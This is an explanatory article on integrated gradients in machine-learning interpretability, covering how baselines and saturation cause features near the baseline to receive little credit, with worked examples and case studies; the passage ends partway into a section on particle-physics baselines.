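# Why integrated gradients gives little credit to features close to the baseline, and how saturation adds noise

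## How integrated gradients divides a prediction among its inputs

Integrated gradients explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It compares the model's output for the input with its output for a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the input's features, which may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the atoms of a molecule. Each feature gets a signed number, called its attribution or credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presented the method and applied it to networks that recognise objects, grade eye disease, classify questions, translate text and screen molecules. The method needs only the model's gradients, so it works on any differentiable model.

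The way integrated gradients calculates credit causes two problems. A feature whose value is close to its baseline usually receives almost no credit, even when the model depends on it. The method also collects gradients where the model's output has stopped changing, and these add noise to the credit of the other features.

### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature. The slope for feature i, written ∂F/∂x_i, is the rate at which the output F changes when x_i alone increases slightly. In a linear model this slope is the feature's coefficient and is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by the feature's value gives the amount the feature added to the prediction. In a deep network the slopes depend on where one measures them. The obvious place is the input itself, which is where Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman measured them for images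 in one of the first methods of this kind. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* reduces their method to three steps: run the image through the network, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, and display the result.

A method that uses only the gradient at the input can fail to credit a feature that changed the output. Take F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function equals x between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the method gives x no credit even though it is the only variable. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to motivate a requirement they call sensitivity: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get non-zero credit.

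This flattening is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, an Unofficial Google Data Science Blog post about the 2017 paper, describes a photograph of a fireboat that the image classifier Inception labelled correctly with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding the products gave 0.000046, less than a twenty-thousandth of the score. The brightest pixels in the resulting picture were below a bridge, away from the boat.

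Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper on the same method, tested whether the network used those odd pixels. In a photograph of a reflex camera, the high-gradient pixels lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers set those regions to black, the score for "reflex camera" rose from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the network had not needed them. That is one picture, but they report that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in others too. They guess that training causes the flatness, because the slopes of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well and the input is far from the decision boundary. If so, we should expect the gradient at the input to be misleading for a confident and accurate model.

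### The formula and completeness

The remedy is to measure the gradient at many places between a baseline and the input, and to average. Write x for the input and x' for the baseline, for example an all-black image of the same size. The straight-line path between them consists of the points x' + α(x − x'), where the path position α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline these points are copies of the image at increasing brightness. The credit of feature i is

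IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient of the model's output with respect to feature i along the path. The term in front, x_i − x'_i, is the difference factor, which measures how far the feature is from its baseline value.

The difference factor comes from the chain rule. As α increases, every feature moves at once, feature i at speed x_i − x'_i. The output therefore changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F/∂x_i, which is the directional derivative along the path. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 must return the total change in output, F(x) − F(x'), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrated gradients takes the sum apart and hands each feature its own term. It follows that the credits always satisfy

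Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x')

This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline if F is continuous and its slopes jump only on a negligible set of points. Networks built from ReLU units meet this condition.

In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average gradient is 1/2. Multiplying this by the difference between input and baseline, which is 2, gives a credit of 1, the whole rise in output.

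With two features, integrated gradients has to divide the prediction between them. Let F(u, v) = u²v, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2). The point at path position α is (α, 2α).

- For u, the slope is 2uv = 4α², whose average over the path is 4/3. The difference factor is 1, so the credit is 4/3.
- For v, the slope is u² = α², whose average is 1/3. The difference factor is 2, so the credit is 2/3.

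The credits add up to 2, and F(1, 2) − F(0, 0) = 2 − 0 = 2.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided. Raising u first changes nothing while v is still 0, so the whole 2 goes to v when it is raised afterwards. In the opposite order, the whole 2 goes to u. Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path, and as the only single path guaranteed to give equal credit to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. They concede that averaging over all the orders, as the Shapley–Shubik method from economics does, also preserves this symmetry but gives different credits. For example, if the function is the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik gives 1/2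 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", which seems right, since both rules are reasonable.

### Computing the integral

No one can solve the integral by hand for an ordinary deep network. In practice a program picks m points on the path, computes the gradient at each, averages, and multiplies by the difference factor:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m

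Completeness provides a check that takes little extra computation. If the sum of the computed credits is far from F(x) − F(x'), the calculation needs to be repeated with more points. The function u²v illustrates how this gap behaves under three common rules for placing and weighting the points.

| Rule | Gradient evaluations | Credit of u | Credit of v | Sum (exact: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand sum, as in the formula above | 10 | 1.540 | 0.770 | 2.310 |
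| Right-hand sum | 50 | 1.374 | 0.687 | 2.060 |
| Right-hand sum | 300 | 1.340 | 0.670 | 2.010 |
| Trapezoidal rule | 11 | 1.340 | 0.670 | 2.010 |
| Gauss–Legendre rule | 2 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 2.000 |

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error of sums that take the gradient at one end of each interval. The bound is the sum, over all intervals, of half the interval's squared width times the rate at which the integrand changes there. With m equal intervals, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m. It is largest for models whose gradients change abruptly along the path.

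The Gauss–Legendre rule is so accurate in the table because the slopes of u²v are polynomials in α, which the rule integrates exactly once it has enough points. It is not guaranteed to be exact for an ordinary network. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained exact credits for networks that process graphs, but they had to build those networks with polynomial units in place of ReLU. Eight gradient evaluations are enough for such a network with four blocks.

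Users generally choose the number of steps by trial and error. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation for a widely used PyTorch implementation, lists 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre rule as defaults. The software can also report the completeness gap. According to a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, the number of steps can run into the thousands.

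Work on language models supports this warning. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 and chose 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) compared prompts with 128 different reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. On this evidence, the 2017 range is often too low for a language model, and a default of 50 is a starting value that needs to be checked.

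The completeness check can miss errors in individual credits. Feng and colleagues prove that the completeness gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral, so errors in individual credits can cancel. For example, let F(u, v) = u² − v² + u, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The slopes along the path are 2α + 1 for u and −2α for v, so the exact credits are 2 and −1. Evaluating the gradient only once, at the input, gives 3 and −2. Both pairs sum to 1, so the gap is zero even though each credit is off by 1. A large gap proves that the computation is too coarse, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the credits are accurate, so it is prudent to double the number of points and see whether the individual credits change.

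### From attributions to a picture

For a colour image, the method returns three credits per pixel, one each for the red, green and blue channels. Making a saliency map requires converting these credits into one brightness value per pixel, which involves choices unrelated to the model.

Programs differ in how they combine the credits of a pixel's three color channels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) adds the credits and then takes the absolute value of the sum, while TensorFlow's tutorial takes the absolute values before adding. A pixel with credits of +0.3, −0.3 and 0 gets 0, shown as black, with the first method and 0.6 with the second. Both methods discard the sign, so a bright pixel may have lowered the score. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs when they explained a network that grades damage to the retina, showing positive credit in green and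 negative credit in red. They found that the rims of lesions counted for the diagnosis and the interiors counted against it, a difference that a map of absolute values would have hidden.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, enough to distort the colour scale, and recommends capping values at the 99th percentile. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the maximum brightness and the rest become visible. The cap makes a map easier to read, but it hides how much of the total credit these pixels receive.

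For display, the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog also multiplies the map by the photograph, so that unimportant parts of the picture go dim. A pixel that is black in the photograph therefore stays black in the display, however much credit it has. This effect comes from the display method and is in addition to any effect of the difference factor.

### The 2017 advice on baselines

Everything above depends on x', which the formula does not determine. Sundararajan and colleagues first recommend choosing a baseline where the model's score is near zero. Completeness then makes the credits add up to roughly F(x), so one can read them as a division of the prediction without mentioning the baseline. A black image meets this condition for Inception, which gives it a score of about zero.

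A near-zero score is not enough to make a good baseline. A very slight change to an image of a microscope can produce an adversarial example that scores zero for "elephant". If that image were the baseline for explaining an elephant picture, the credits would partly reflect the microscope and the engineered perturbation. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" therefore recommends that the baseline also carry no signal, and suggests black for images. Random noise would meet the same condition, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Later work disputed the choice of black because black pixels can be part of the object.

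For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the all-zero embedding as the baseline. An embedding is the vector of numbers a network uses to represent a word. No word has the all-zero vector, so this baseline is not a valid input. The paper's justification is that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. Captum also uses zero when the user doesn't specify a baseline, regardless of what zero means in the data.

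The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog adds that the baseline must be far enough from the input to be outside the flat region. It says the plain gradient fails because it in effect uses a baseline only slightly different from the input, which is too close.

### Two senses of "near the baseline"

"Close to the baseline" can describe a feature or a point on the path. In a photograph with a black baseline and brightness measured from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.02 is a feature close to its baseline value, while a pixel at 0.9 is not. Integrated gradients multiplies the dark pixel's average gradient along the path by its difference factor, which stays at 0.02 wherever on the path the gradient is measured.

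A point on the path can also be near the baseline. At α = 0.05, every pixel is close to black, even the bright one, at 0.045. The bright pixel's difference factor is still 0.9, because that factor is the input value minus the baseline value at every point on the path, and the gradient at α = 0.05 counts as much in the average as any other. That gradient may well be among the largest, because an image classifier's output often climbs at small α and is nearly flat after that.

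## Why a feature close to its baseline value receives little credit

Suppose a program applies integrated gradients to a photograph, using a black baseline and 50 steps along the path. A bright pixel at 0.9 rises by 0.018 at each step, while a dark pixel at 0.02 rises by 0.0004. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's slope by this increase at every step and adds up the products to get the pixel's credit. If both pixels have the same slope at every step, the bright one gets 45 times as much credit as the dark one.

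### The difference factor

The chain-rule argument that produced the difference factor on the straight line works for any path from the baseline to the input. Let γ(α) be the point on the path at position α, so that γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x, and let γ_i'(α) be the speed at which feature i moves there. For such a path, Sundararajan and colleagues define the credit as

credit_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i × γ_i'(α) dα

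On the straight line the speed is always x_i − x'_i, so the formula reduces to this difference times the average gradient. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, call these two parts "Delta" and "Cumulated Gradients", and point out that Delta gives more weight to features farther from the baseline. Delta depends only on the input and the baseline, so it contains no information about the model.

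For some models, the difference factor alone determines how integrated gradients divides the credit. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, all features have the same slope at every point, so they also have the same average gradient. With a baseline of zeros, their credits are proportional to their values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists this property as an axiom called proportionality and illustrates it with (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1). The output is 216, and integrated gradients gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, a ratio of 5 to 1. In a model of this kind, pixels at 0.9 and 0.02 get credits in the ratio 45 to 1, whatever function the model applies to the sum.

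### An upper limit on the credit

In most models the slopes differ between features, so the ratio of distances does not settle the ratio of credits. It does set a limit. An average cannot be larger in size than the largest value that went into it, so

|IG_i(x)| ≤ |x_i − x'_i| × M_i

where M_i is the largest size of ∂F/∂x_i anywhere on the path. For a feature close to its baseline value, the limit is low unless the slope is steep. For a feature exactly at its baseline value, the limit is zero, so the credit is exactly zero in any model with finite slopes. As Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, put it for images, a pixel with the colour value (0, 0, 0) gets exactly 0 from a black baseline, and any single baseline makes the method insensitive to pixels equal or close to it. A finer computation does not help, because the program multiplies by the difference factor however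 many gradients it has averaged.

Giving zero credit to a feature at its baseline value is consistent with the sensitivity requirement from 2017, which demands credit only for a feature that differs from its baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the zero as a separate requirement called "missingness", under which the credit of feature i must be 0 if x_i = x'_i. Missingness is one of three axioms from which Lundberg and Lee derived their widely used method SHAP in 2017.

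Which pixels get little credit depends on the baseline, and they are the dark ones if the baseline is black. Engineers often rescale images before feeding them to a network, so that the average over the training images becomes 0. A baseline of all zeros is then an image of average colour, and pixels near that average get little credit. Similarly, when a program standardises each column in a table of data to an average of 0, a person of average height is at the zero baseline for height, so height gets no credit for that person's prediction.

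A similar limit holds for every path. Replacing the slope in the general formula with its largest size M_i gives

|credit_i| ≤ M_i × ∫₀¹ |γ_i'(α)| dα

The integral is the total distance that feature i travels, counting movement in both directions. If the feature never reverses direction, this distance equals |x_i − x'_i|, and the limit is the same as for the straight line, except that M_i now refers to the slopes on the new path. A feature that ends at its starting value can therefore receive credit only if the path moves it away and back.

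### The dark-centre example

A model with two pixels shows how integrated gradients can give little credit to a feature that the output depends on. The model's output is F(s, c) = s(1 − c), where s is the brightness of the surround and c is the brightness of the centre, both between 0 and 1. The model detects a dark spot on a bright background. Its output is 1 for a white surround with a black centre, and 0 if the surround is black or the centre is white. For the input s = 1, c = 0.05, the output is 0.95.

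The slope for s is 1 − c and the slope for c is −s. With a black baseline, the path runs through the points (α, 0.05α), so the slopes for s and c are 1 − 0.05α and −α. With a white baseline, it runs through the points (1, 1 − 0.95α), so the slopes are 0.95α and −1.

| Baseline | Feature | Difference factor | Average gradient | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | Surround s | 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
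| Black (0, 0) | Centre c | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.025 |
| White (1, 1) | Surround s | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | Centre c | −0.95 | −1 | 0.95 |

The model gives 0 for both the black and the white image, so the credits sum to 0.95 with either baseline. Both baselines also pass the 2017 test of a near-zero score, so neither that test nor completeness distinguishes them. But the black baseline gives the surround more than 0.95 and the centre slightly negative credit, while the white baseline gives all the credit to the centre.

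The model's output is high only when the centre is dark and the surround is bright. Changing only the surround to 0, or only the centre to 1, lowers the output from 0.95 to 0. With the black baseline, the centre is already dark. It brightens only slightly along the path, which lowers the output, so its credit is small and negative, and all of the increase comes from the surround. With the white baseline, the surround is already bright, and the darkening of the centre produces the whole increase. In both cases, the feature that already meets its condition at the baseline gets almost no credit.

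A path that moves a feature away from its baseline value and back can give the feature a lot of credit, even if it ends close to that value. In the same example, one such path starts at the black baseline and brightens the centre from 0 to 1 while the surround is still black, which leaves the output at 0. It then brightens the surround from 0 to 1, and the output stays at 0 because the centre is white. Finally, it darkens the centre from 1 to 0.05, which raises the output to 0.95. The centre has then travelled a distance of 1.95 and is 0.05 from its baseline value. It gets the whole 0.95 and the surround gets 0, exactly as with the white baseline, because the path has passed through the white image.

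However, a detour does not guarantee credit. If the surround brightens first, the output rises to 1, falls to 0 as the centre turns white, and returns to 0.95 as the centre darkens again. The surround gets 1 and the centre gets −1 + 0.95 = −0.05. The centre's brightness changes by the same total amount as before, but the contributions from brightening and darkening nearly cancel.

### Short distance, large credit

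A feature's credit is its distance from the baseline times its average slope along the path, so a steep enough slope can make up for a short distance. For example, with a baseline of zeros, F = x₁x₂ has an output of 0.01 at the input (0.01, 1). The slope for x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.5 along the path, and the slope for x₂ is x₁, which averages 0.005. The credits are therefore 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for x₁ and 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 for x₂. Although x₂ moves a hundred times as far, the slope for x₁ is a hundred times as steep, which exactly offsets the difference. In any product of n features with a baseline of zeros, each feature gets one n-th of the output, however small its value.

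A feature near its baseline can even receive most of the credit. Let F = 0.9 × min(1, x₁/0.02) + 0.1 × x₂, with a baseline of zeros and the input (0.02, 1), where the output is 1. Between 0 and 0.02 the slope for x₁ is 0.9/0.02 = 45, so x₁ gets 0.02 × 45 = 0.9 and x₂ gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The credit of x₁ equals the upper limit because the slope is at its largest along the whole path. The credit would still fall to 0.09 at x₁ = 0.002 and to 0 at x₁ = 0, so the steep slope only narrows the range of values over which the credit is low.

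A feature's numerical distance from its baseline depends on the unit of measurement. If x₁ is a length of 0.02 metres, it is also 20 millimetres, and a slope of 45 per metre is 0.045 per millimetre, so the product of length and slope is 0.9 in both units. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property affine scale invariance and illustrate it with temperature, where the credit should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit as long as the baseline is converted too. Comparing features by their numerical distance from the baseline therefore makes little sense in a table that mixes ages with incomes, but it is meaningful in an image because all the pixels share one brightness scale. A feature exactly at its baseline value gets zero credit in any unit.

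A feature far from the baseline may also get no credit. In the earlier example min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the feature farther from the baseline gets nothing. Kapishnikov and colleagues found other cases by generating random two-pixel models. Each model gave a score of 1 when both pixels had the value 127 on a scale from 0 to 255. It gave a random score between 0 and 0.5 at the other points of a 20 by 20 grid, with smooth interpolation between points. Any small change to either pixel from 127 lowered the score sharply, but integrated gradients gave one of the two pixels zero credit in some of these models. Both pixels were equally far from a black baseline, so the difference in credit came from the slopes in regions far from the input, where positive and negative slopes can cancel.

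### What "disproportionate" can mean

A feature's credit, its distance times its average gradient, differs from how much the output would change if the feature took another value. The table compares the two for the examples above. Its last column gives the largest change in output, in either direction, from moving only that feature to another value between 0 and 1.

| Model and baseline | Feature and value | Distance from baseline | Credit | Largest possible change |
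|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(1 − c), black | s = 1 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| s(1 − c), black | c = 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.95 |
| s(1 − c), white | s = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| s(1 − c), white | c = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| x₁x₂, zeros | x₁ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| x₁x₂, zeros | x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 × min(1, x₁/0.02) + 0.1x₂, zeros | x₁ = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 × min(1, x₁/0.02) + 0.1x₂, zeros | x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

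Surround and centre can change the output by the same amount, but with a black baseline, one gets a credit of 0.975 and the other gets −0.025. In the product, x₁ could change the output 99 times as much as x₂, yet the two get equal credit. The credit matches the largest possible change only in the last model, where the features do not interact, and even there the match depends on the input. For example, at x₁ = 0 the credit would be 0, although raising x₁ to 0.02 or more would add 0.9 to the output.

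The dark centre's low credit is out of proportion to the effect of changing the centre, but not to what the formula measures, which is the share of the output's change from baseline to input that arises as this feature moves. Morasso and colleagues distinguish a feature's influence relative to a baseline from the effect of a tiny change at the input. For the dark-centre input, the slope is 0.95 for the surround and −1 for the centre, so the centre matters slightly more when measured by tiny changes.

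Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) to show how attributions depend on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ changes between the baseline and the input. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions. That interpretation seems right, but a user who sees only the 0 could easily conclude that the model ignores x₁, even though setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

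Zero credit can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a bank's model that has refused someone a loan. An explanation may help the applicant more if it covers only what the applicant can change, such as a missing school diploma, and leaves out age. A baseline with the applicant's own age does this, because age then receives no credit even if the model relies on it heavily. The same baseline would be a bad choice for a user who wants to know whether the model discriminates by age.

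### Baseline Shapley gives the same zero

Neither gradients nor the integral causes the zero credit, since Baseline Shapley uses neither and also produces it. Baseline Shapley is Sundararajan and Najmi's adaptation to predictions of the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide the cost or gain of a joint project among the participants. The method starts from the baseline and switches the features to their input values one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets the change in output from its switch, and its final credit is the average of these changes over all possible orders.

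For the dark-centre example with a black baseline there are two orders:

- Surround first: the output goes from 0 to 1 and then to 0.95, so the surround gets 1 and the centre −0.05.
- Centre first: the output stays at 0 and then goes to 0.95, so the centre gets 0 and the surround 0.95.

The averages are 0.975 for the surround and −0.025 for the centre, the same as with integrated gradients. With a white baseline, the surround is already 1, so switching it changes nothing in either order. The surround therefore gets 0 and the centre gets 0.95.

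*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give identical credits for any sum of smooth functions of single features, and for any product of distinct features. The result extends to weighted sums of such terms. It therefore covers the dark-centre model (s − sc), the product x₁x₂ and the model with the steep slope, so all the credits in the table above would be the same under Baseline Shapley.

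For other models the two methods disagree. In the earlier example u²v, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), integrated gradients gives 4/3 to u and 2/3 to v, while Baseline Shapley gives 1 to each. But both methods still give no credit to a feature at its baseline value. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, so that u already has its input value, both give 0 to u and 2 to v. Feng, Zhou and colleagues derive the credits in a model with the term x₁x₂² for an arbitrary baseline. The two methods' formulas differ, but each credit contains the factor x_i − x'_i, though seeing it in one of them requires factoring a difference of squares.

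If x_i = x'_i, switching feature i from its baseline value to its actual value does not change the output, whatever order the features are switched in, so its credit, the average of these changes, is 0. This proof does not use slopes, so it also covers models built from decision trees, to which integrated gradients does not apply. When a feature is only close to its baseline value, smoothness matters. In a smooth model, switching the feature changes the output by at most the distance between the two values times the largest slope between them, so the credit is small unless the slope is steep. In a decision tree, a value of 0.02 and a baseline of 0 may lie on opposite sides of a threshold at 0.01, and crossing it can change the output by any amount.

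Research on tabular data had already found that Shapley values give no credit to a feature at its baseline value. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call this the "zero-baseline insensitivity problem". They describe a classifier whose features record whether something is present (1) or absent (0). With a baseline of zeros, absent items get no credit, even when their absence decided the prediction.

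*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a feature's credit can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. With a baseline of zeros, being male gets a credit of 0 under one numerical coding of gender and −10 under another. This does not contradict affine scale invariance, which applies only when the baseline is recoded along with the input. Here the baseline stays at 0 while the meaning of 0 changes, so the comparison changes too. A baseline of average values gives gender the same credit under either coding, but in the paper's example it gives height and weight a credit of 0 because the person's height and weight equal the average.

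Sundararajan and Najmi connect Baseline Shapley to integrated gradients by cutting each feature's move from its baseline value into m equal steps of size (x_i − x'_i)/m and applying the Shapley value to all the steps. As m grows, the result approaches integrated gradients if the model is smooth. A feature at its baseline value has steps of size 0 for every m, so it gets no credit from Baseline Shapley, integrated gradients, or any stage in between.

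Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, connect Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients differently. Their method puts the features in a random order, divides the order into groups, and moves one group at a time from the baseline to the input along a straight line. It then averages over all orders, or over a sample of them when there are too many. Groups of one feature give Baseline Shapley, and a single group containing all features gives integrated gradients. While one group moves, the other features stay fixed and receive no credit. A feature whose baseline and input values are equal stays fixed even when its own group moves, so its credit is 0 for every group size.

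The zero therefore comes from comparing the input with a single baseline. Integration is one way to divide the resulting change in output among the features. Any other method that moves each feature directly from its baseline value to its input value also gives no credit to a feature whose two values are the same.

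## What the low credit does to saliency maps, and whether it is a mistake

Pixels of the same colour often lie together in a photograph and belong to the same object. If that colour matches the baseline, the saliency map omits a connected region of the picture, such as an animal's body or a dark patch of skin. Completeness fixes the sum of the credits, so the whole sum goes to the remaining pixels.

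### Dark objects and a black baseline

Kapishnikov and colleagues give the example of a black beetle on a bright background. With a black baseline, the centre of the beetle gets almost no credit, and bright background pixels get credit instead. When they add a white baseline, both dark and bright pixels get credit. The photograph and the network stay the same, so the beetle's missing credit in the first map comes from the black baseline.

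*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* contains a similar map for a photograph of a killer whale, one of four that the image classifier Inception V4 labelled correctly and with high confidence. The whale's black parts stay dark in the map. In the map for another of the four, a goldfinch, the green background lights up. In an interactive figure, the reader can pick a baseline colour from a photograph, and pixels of that colour then go dark in the map, even where they are part of the main object. A white baseline could therefore make the whale's black skin show up, but its white patches would go dark.

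These pictures do not prove that the network used the missing parts. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that a network may also rely on an object's surroundings. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients credited pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. Inception may likewise have used the greenery behind the goldfinch. But a map with a black baseline cannot show whether the network used a perfectly black pixel, because that pixel's credit is always 0.

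In medicine, the part missing from a saliency map may be the one the doctor most needs to see. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify skin lesions as melanoma, ordinary moles or benign keratosis. They used random images as baselines instead of a black one because black is strongly associated with melanoma. With a black baseline, they expected the difference factor to approach zero in the lesion, which would then get no importance.

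They base their argument on the formula and show no map with a black baseline to confirm it. They also overstate the effect for lesions that are dark but not black. If a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and the healthy skin around it 0.8, the lesion pixel gets a quarter of the credit that a skin pixel gets for the same average gradient. Still, the loss is greatest for the colour that most suggests melanoma, so avoiding the black baseline was sensible. Margeloiu and colleagues note that a black image is a common baseline for diabetic eye disease, so the same baseline may suit one medical task and not another.

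The documentation of Alibi, a software library that computes integrated gradients for TensorFlow models, describes a classifier that labels photographs as day or night. With a black baseline, the dark pixels get no credit, although they are probably what makes a photograph look like night. Unlike in the beetle example, a black image probably gets a high score for the class being explained, "night". If the black image and the night photograph both score about 1, the credits sum to about 0, so any positive and negative credits in the map must roughly cancel. The 2017 advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero score would rule out black here but not for the beetle, since a black image should score close to zero for "beetle".

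### What rescaling and preprocessing do to the map

Converting credits into brightness makes small credits even harder to see. Margeloiu and colleagues add the absolute credits of a pixel's three colour channels, cap the sum at the 99th percentile and rescale it to between 0 and 1. Suppose two pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.02 have the same average gradient, and the brighter one's credit is at the cap. On a screen with levels from 0 to 255, the brighter pixel appears at 255 and the darker one at about 6, which most viewers would see as black.

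Capping brightens both pixels, so it is not the reason the darker one is hard to see. If the largest credit in the picture is ten times the cap, the two pixels would appear at about level 25 and level 1 without capping. The darker one remains practically invisible with the cap because the program still divides its small credit by a much larger one. A viewer cannot tell whether such a pixel has a small credit or none.

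Preprocessing determines which colour disappears. When it subtracts the average colour, a baseline of zeros represents an image of that colour. Many networks use the average and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the red channel, the program usually subtracts an average of 0.485 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.229. The table shows the effect on three values of red.

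| Red value in the photograph | Value the network receives | Distance from a black baseline | Distance from a baseline of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in black) | −2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 0.485 (the average) | 0 | 2.12 | 0 |
| 1 (as in white) | 2.25 | 4.37 | 2.25 |

The default baseline of zeros sets all three channels to their averages, which gives a brownish grey. The black beetle therefore keeps its credit, but a brownish-grey moth would lose it. To get a black baseline for such a network, the user has to enter −2.12 for red and the corresponding values for green and blue.

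Margeloiu and colleagues also normalise their images with these ImageNet statistics. In their network, a baseline of zeros would therefore allow the black parts of a lesion to receive credit, but give little to any part whose colour is close to the ImageNet average. If a paper reports only "a zero baseline", readers cannot tell which parts of the picture the method could not credit.

### A forecast with a known answer

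In a photograph, nobody knows independently which pixels the network needs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoided this problem by training a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system. This is a set of three equations from 1963 that researchers use as a standard example of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state (x, y, z) traces a butterfly-shaped figure called the attractor. It circles within one wing for a while and then crosses to the other. Near the centre of the attractor, where x and y are close to 0, a small change in either can send the state into a different wing. The network receives the current state and predicts the state 0.25 time units later. Its predictions explained 99.99% of the variance on test data.

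Higgs and colleagues then compared several attribution methods at points across the attractor, adding up each input's absolute scores for the three outputs. The plain gradient was small on the wings and largest near the centre, where y mattered most, followed by x. This agrees with the equations. Integrated gradients, with the average state as the baseline, gave all three inputs little importance around the centre.

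The difference factor explains the low scores of x and y. The Lorenz equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so each averages 0 over a long run. At the centre, both are close to their baseline values, so integrated gradients gives them little credit there, even though the forecast is most sensitive to them in that region.

A badly trained network could produce the same pattern. To get a reference independent of the network, Higgs and colleagues took the derivatives from the Lorenz equations and put them into the formula of each family of methods. The references were the plain derivative, the derivative multiplied by the state, and the derivative integrated along a path from the baseline. Apart from one variant of another method, the size of the scores computed from the network correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference that used the matching formula. With a reference from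 a different family, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. The low importance near the centre therefore appears to come from the formula, since the exact equations give much the same scores with the same formula.

This case has less total credit to divide than the beetle example. The beetle photograph as a whole is far from a black image, and the network's score changes a lot between them, so bright pixels can receive the credit that dark pixels do not. A Lorenz state close to the average in all three variables has a forecast close to the forecast for the average state, provided the slopes are not too steep, so there is little credit for any input to receive.

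### Particle collisions and a baseline of zeros

Outside images, a vector of zeros often has no clear meaning. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, studied a network that had to separate simulated collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks (the signal) from ordinary collisions (the background). Its inputs included momenta, masses and distances between the particles and jets (narrow sprays of particles) that a detector would record.

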